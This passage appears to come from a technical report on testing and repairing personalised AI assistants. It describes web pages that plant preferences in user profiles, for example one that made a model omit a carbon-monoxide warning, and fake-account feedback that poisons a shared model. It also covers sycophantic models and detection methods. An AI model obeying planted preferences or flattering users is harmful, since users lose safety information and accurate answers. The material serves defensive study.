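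Okite and colleagues tested fourteen models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families. Breakage was 5.0% for GPT-4.1, 5.6% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 26.3% for Mistral-7B. In one example, a model correctly answered that a cat can die only once, but chose "A cat has nine lives" after it received a preference about how to explain things.

Breakage isn't the same as the overall loss of accuracy, because some wrong answers become right. If $b$ is the breakage rate and $v$ the performance variation, the number of newly correct answers, as a share of the originally correct ones, is

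$$g=\frac{1-b}{1-v}-1$$

For GPT-4.1, $v$ is 8.5%, so $g$ is about 3.8% and the net loss is about 1.2%. For Mistral-7B, $v$ is 34.6% and the net loss is about 14%. Some of the breakage may come from adding any text to the prompt. Adding five irrelevant preferences, such as a liking for vegan skincare, broke 5.5% of the large Llama model's correct answers, almost the same share as adding one relevant preference did. A builder who repeats the test should include neutral text of similar length as a control.

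Okite and colleagues also propose a remedy, Pref-Aligner. The model first answers without seeing the preference. A second call to the same model then receives the answer and the preference, and edits the answer only if the preference is relevant. The table compares this with simply putting the preference in the prompt, in percent:

| Model | Breakage, before → after | Alignment failure, before → after | Robustness error, before → after |
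|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.8 → 3.7 | 3.2 → 3.6 | 12.6 → 6.8 |
| Llama3-70B | 5.6 → 1.1 | 4.4 → 5.6 | 9.0 → 6.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 17.3 → 14.9 | 12.9 → 5.3 | 26.1 → 18.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 16.8 → 12.5 | 7.6 → 7.0 | 20.9 → 18.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.3 → 30.9 | 12.4 → 4.2 | 33.8 → 33.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4 → 2.4 | 7.2 → 26.1 | 20.5 → 27.4 |
| Janus-7B | 21.9 → 5.2 | 19.5 → 87.4 | 34.6 → 88.9 |

The reported average improvement is 25%, but the main comparison includes only the first four models. Janus and Qwen3-8B broke fewer answers largely by ignoring more preferences. The method is promising for some models, but a builder needs to measure both broken answers and ignored preferences before adopting it.

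#### Missing warnings and misleading memories

A multiple-choice test can't detect an answer that is correct but leaves out something important. Cahyono tested five newer models on 100 everyday questions, each with two or three facts the user needed to know. In one scenario, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain. After a web page planted a preference for short answers without warnings, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite replied "Under an eave or awning" and left out the danger of carbon monoxide.

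A genuine preference had a similar effect. When the profile recorded that the user "prefers short, simple answers", the share of answers missing a critical fact rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Across the five models, 78–96% of these incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Language models wrote the scenarios and judged the answers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but only the profile differed between the conditions compared.

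Cahyono then tried two remedies on users who were anxious, preferred brevity and asked the model to keep it simple. The first, an instruction never to leave out important information, cut the share of Gemini's answers with unannounced omissions from 54% to 5%. But 58% of its answers still lacked a critical fact, down from 68%, so the instruction mostly made Gemini disclose omissions rather than avoid them. The second, having the model list the essential points before it saw the user's profile, restored more of the content in four of the five models. Like Pref-Aligner, this method separates what the answer must contain from how to present it.

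False beliefs in a profile can also make a model's factual answers less accurate. Xiang and colleagues asked objective questions with a misleading memory in the user's history. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% correctly without memory and 56–63% with memory, depending on which of seven memory systems it used. Telling the model to be cautious about memory improved its accuracy by up to 31.6% when memory conflicted with evidence, but lowered it by 13–21% on tasks that needed personalisation.

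The test set therefore needs both questions where the profile should affect the answer and questions where it shouldn't. *PersistBench* has 400 cases in which memories could leak into unrelated answers or cause sycophancy, and 100 in which using them is helpful. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes a benchmark that pairs factual and personalised questions within the same user's sessions.

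### Comparing the old and new shared models

A shared model needs a different test, because an attack may change its answers on only one subject. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions spread evenly over 1,000 subjects, and a model answers 90% correctly. If poisoning cuts its accuracy on one subject from 90% to 10%, the overall score falls by 0.08 percentage points, which is too small to detect when the margin of error is about 0.6 points. The benchmark may not cover the subject at all, which helps explain why Zephyr's general-knowledge score barely changed after a successful attack.

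The provider can narrow the search by looking for subjects where a few accounts supplied most of the feedback. If account $i$ gave a share $s_i$ of the ratings on a subject, a useful measure is the effective number of accounts:

$$N=\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Sixty accounts with one rating each give $N=60$. If one account gives 40 ratings and 20 others give one each, there are still 60 ratings, but $N$ is only 2.2. The comparison could then work as follows:

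1. Group the new feedback by subject and list the subjects with a low $N$.
2. Write questions that an ordinary user might ask about each one. Include open-ended questions and, where relevant, requests for code.
3. Have the old and new models answer each question several times with the same settings.
4. Check the answers against facts or software tests where possible. Human judges shouldn't know which model wrote which answer.
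5. Repeat this on subjects with widespread feedback, to learn how much an ordinary update changes answers.

Suppose the old model writes the insecure certificate setting in 2 of 100 scripts and the new model in 12. A gap this large would arise by chance about once in 100 comparisons. If the provider checks 500 subjects, about five may show gaps this large when nothing is wrong, so it should retest the subjects with the largest gaps using fresh questions.

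Even a real difference doesn't prove poisoning, because an update usually includes other changes. A more expensive test is to train the new model twice, with and without the suspicious feedback, and compare the results. The method can also miss an attack, because an attacker with 60 fake accounts can make $N$ look normal. The provider should therefore also test subjects where a mistake would be especially harmful, such as security settings and medical doses, whatever their $N$.

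### Monitoring after release

A gradual release limits how many people a missed problem can affect. The provider can set thresholds for stopping the release, then give the update to 1% of users first. The thresholds shouldn't all depend on ratings and usage, since both looked good before OpenAI released its sycophantic model.

Warning signs in profiles include a sudden rise in entries from one website and many users deleting the same new entry. To monitor the shared model, the provider can ask it a fixed set of questions after every update and watch for bursts of ratings on subjects that few people usually rate.

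Users won't report every problem. The user with the generator, for example, has no reason to complain about a warning she never saw. The provider should therefore regularly run test questions with and without typical user profiles, and check what is missing from the answers given with a profile.

### Stopping the damage and restoring an earlier version

When something goes wrong, the provider should first pause profile updates from the suspected source, or all updates if the source is unknown, and keep new ratings out of training. It should also save the logs, which it will need to find the cause.

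Next, it can restore an earlier profile or model. Suppose a web page planted "leave out the code" in the programmer's profile on 3 March and she notices on 20 March. Restoring the copy from 2 March removes the entry, but also everything she has taught the assistant since then. It is better to start from the old copy and replay the later updates, leaving out those that came from the page. This works only if the system logged every update with its source, including which entries went into each summary.

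Restoring a shared model's old weights is simpler, but the bad ratings stay in the provider's database, and the next training run will use them again unless someone finds and removes them. The old model may also contain earlier damage, so it needs the same tests as the new one.

### Tracing harmful labels

Provenance shows where a profile entry came from. Finding the labels behind a shared model's behaviour is harder, because every label changed the same weights. Influence functions estimate how much each one contributed. The developer collects trusted examples of correct behaviour and asks whether giving a label slightly more weight in training would make the model worse on them. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply this to reward models:

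$$I_i = -\,\nabla L^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the training loss on label $i$, and $L$ is the loss on the trusted examples. Each gradient $\nabla$ is the direction of parameter change that would raise the corresponding loss fastest. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves, and so how far extra weight on one label would move the parameters. A positive $I_i$ means the label makes the model worse on the trusted examples.

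Suppose a model has two parameters, and leave out $H$ for simplicity. If the trusted examples have gradient $(2, 0)$ and the label has gradient $(-1, 3)$, training on the label moves the parameters in the direction $(1, -3)$. This raises the trusted loss by 2 units for each unit of step size, so the label is harmful.

Min and colleagues tested how well influence functions detect corrupted labels. They flipped some of 15,000 labels to favour longer or more sycophantic answers, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model. They measured detection by the AUC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen flipped label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen untouched one, so guessing gives 0.5. Influence functions scored 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for other methods that score each label.

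An AUC of 0.80 still leaves many false alarms. In the length test, about 980 labels were flipped. If the scores of flipped and untouched labels follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 64% of the flipped labels (about 630) also flags 20% of the untouched ones (about 2,800).

The researchers also searched the original dataset, without adding any flips. Human reviewers found that 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels were wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. But 38 of the suspicious labels were correct, so people should review flagged labels before deleting them.

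The trusted examples have to match the problem. As few as 50 worked well, but examples from a different dataset lowered the AUC for length to 0.62. For an attack on one company, the provider would need correct answers about that company, which it can get from the comparison of old and new models. The method is practical at moderate scale. Preparing 100,000 comparisons took 11.1 hours, and calculating their influence then took about 92 seconds.

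Min and colleagues simulated biased raters, not attackers trying to hide. *Delta-Influence* (2024) addresses deliberate poisoning and can identify the training data responsible from a single affected example. Retraining without that data removed several kinds of attack. This is less certain to work for a few hundred ratings in a large language model.

### Removing bad data and retraining

To remove false information from a profile, the provider must delete the false entry and everything derived from it. If a user has a personal adapter, the provider can delete the bad labels and retrain the adapter, which takes little compute.

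Retraining a shared model is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to make a trained model forget particular data (machine unlearning). For example, *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) proposes reversing the updates that harmful labels caused in the reward model, then fine-tuning the language model with the corrected rewards.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2025) concludes that unlearning methods are not ready for practical use against poisoning and currently offer limited benefit over retraining. It also warns that narrow evaluations can create false confidence that a method has worked.

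Retraining removes only the bad data that somebody has found. In the experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), manipulated examples made up 1% of the training data, and the harmful effects remained even after retraining without 80% of them. One unlearning method removed a hidden-trigger attack when only 10% of the manipulated data had been identified, but it failed completely on another kind of manipulation and noticeably lowered general accuracy.

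If an attacker gave 500 hostile ratings and the provider finds 400, 100 remain, the same number that shifted Zephyr's choices about fake financial news. A provider that can't be confident of finding nearly all the hostile ratings should exclude all recent public feedback on the subject, including honest ratings, and retrain from a version of the model from before the attack.

The last step is to test again, using both the questions that revealed the problem and reworded versions of them. If a user profile was corrected, testers should check that the deleted preference no longer affects answers and that genuine ones still do. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) includes tests of whether assistants stop using information that a user has explicitly removed. The provider can then turn learning back on, starting with a small group of users.

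### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act makes some of this work compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs, and mitigate any such feedback loops. A model that flatters users and then trains on their approval would create such a loop. The article also requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

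A July 2026 regulation amending the Act postponed these duties. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) incorporates the changes into the Act's text. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in products covered by EU safety law, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported when negotiators reached the deal.

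Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its use. Most personal writing assistants won't, but a personalised tutor that a college uses to assess its students probably would. It is less clear whether a system "continues to learn" in the sense of Article 15 if its users' profiles change but the model's weights don't. A developer of such a tutor would be wise to assume that it does, since a false profile entry can affect a student's assessment just as a change in the weights can.
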